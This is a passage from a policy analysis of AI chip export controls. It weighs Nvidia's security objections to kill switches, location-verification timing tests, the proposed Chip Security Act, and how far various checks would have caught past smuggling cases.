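Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips should not contain backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit any hidden way to control a chip. He distinguished these from optional software that the customer controls.

That argument is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against a timing test. A chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough location, but the test does not let anyone read the customer's data or turn the chip off. Any new software that communicates over the internet can have flaws, so independent experts should examine it, though data centres already run a lot of software with the same risk.

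The security objection may become more relevant. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This requirement would solve much of the problem of silent chips, because a smuggled chip without a licence would be far less useful. It would also give whoever issues the licences the power to disable a customer's data centre, which is close to what Reber warned about.

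The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not confirm this and Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia is developing the same technology, which supports his account. "Untested" is a fairer criticism than "infeasible", at least for the timing method.

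The effect of location checks on customers' trust is harder to assess. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such mechanisms would preserve global trust in American technology. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, partly because US lawmakers had called for chips to be tracked. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might dislike an American company knowing where its chips are. If Chinese chips were good enough, some buyers would switch to them, and the United States would then know even less about those buyers' computing power.

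Trackable chips could make trade easier. If a Malaysian data centre can prove that its chips have not moved, BIS has less reason to refuse or delay its licence. Honest buyers in the five countries that now need licences might accept tracking in exchange for faster approval.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more fundamental criticism that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties.

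### Which known routes these checks would have caught

Timing software was not available for most of the chips in the criminal cases, so sellers can't fairly be blamed for not using it in 2024, but document checks and inspections were available.

| Route | Paper checks | Inspection | Location software |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthMade's false end users | Good, if the supplier contacted the end users directly | Good, if anyone visited the declared site | Good, because the servers would never reply from Malaysia |
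| Gatekeeper's lies to Lenovo and relabelled boards | Good for the second order, if Lenovo called the Thai company | Poor, because the boards spent only a short time in each warehouse | None in transit; useful once the chips were due to be running |
| The Supermicro buyer's copies | Poor, because a real company placed the orders and insiders helped with its records | Good only if inspectors switched the machines on | Good, because a non-working copy can't reply |
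| The Keelung case's insider | Poor, if the insider could approve false information | Good, if somebody else made the visit | Good, if the insider could not suppress the warnings |
| Megaspeed, if chips left Malaysia | Good for its finances and ownership | Good with a complete list of chips | Good for installed chips, poor for those in warehouses |
| Remote use from China | Useful only if the seller asks who the tenants are | None from checking the machines | None |

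Better technology would have helped most in the Supermicro case. The buyer could pass an ordinary paper check and, allegedly, an ordinary inspection, but attestation would have exposed the copies within minutes. For EarthMade and the second Gatekeeper order, a phone call to the supposed end user might have been enough.

Smugglers would adapt to the timing test. A buyer who knew about it might install the chips in Malaysia, let them respond for a few months, and then report them as broken before sending them to China. At the normal replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, a site with 10,000 chips should lose about 45 a year. A site that reported 2,000 failures would have to show the broken chips. Smugglers could still take a few chips at a time, but this would be slower and more expensive, and large clusters need thousands.

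Inspections and location checks don't show who is using chips remotely. In a data centre that rents chips to Chinese companies, inspectors could match every serial number, and every chip could respond to a location check within a few milliseconds, because the chips are where they should be.

To find out who uses a cloud company's chips, an auditor would have to compare its customer list with its records of how much computing power each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit and rate it as moderately effective but relatively intrusive. The November rule on remote access gives operators a reason to keep such records. The auditor would also have to check who owns the customers, because a Chinese company can rent chips through a front company just as it can buy them through one.
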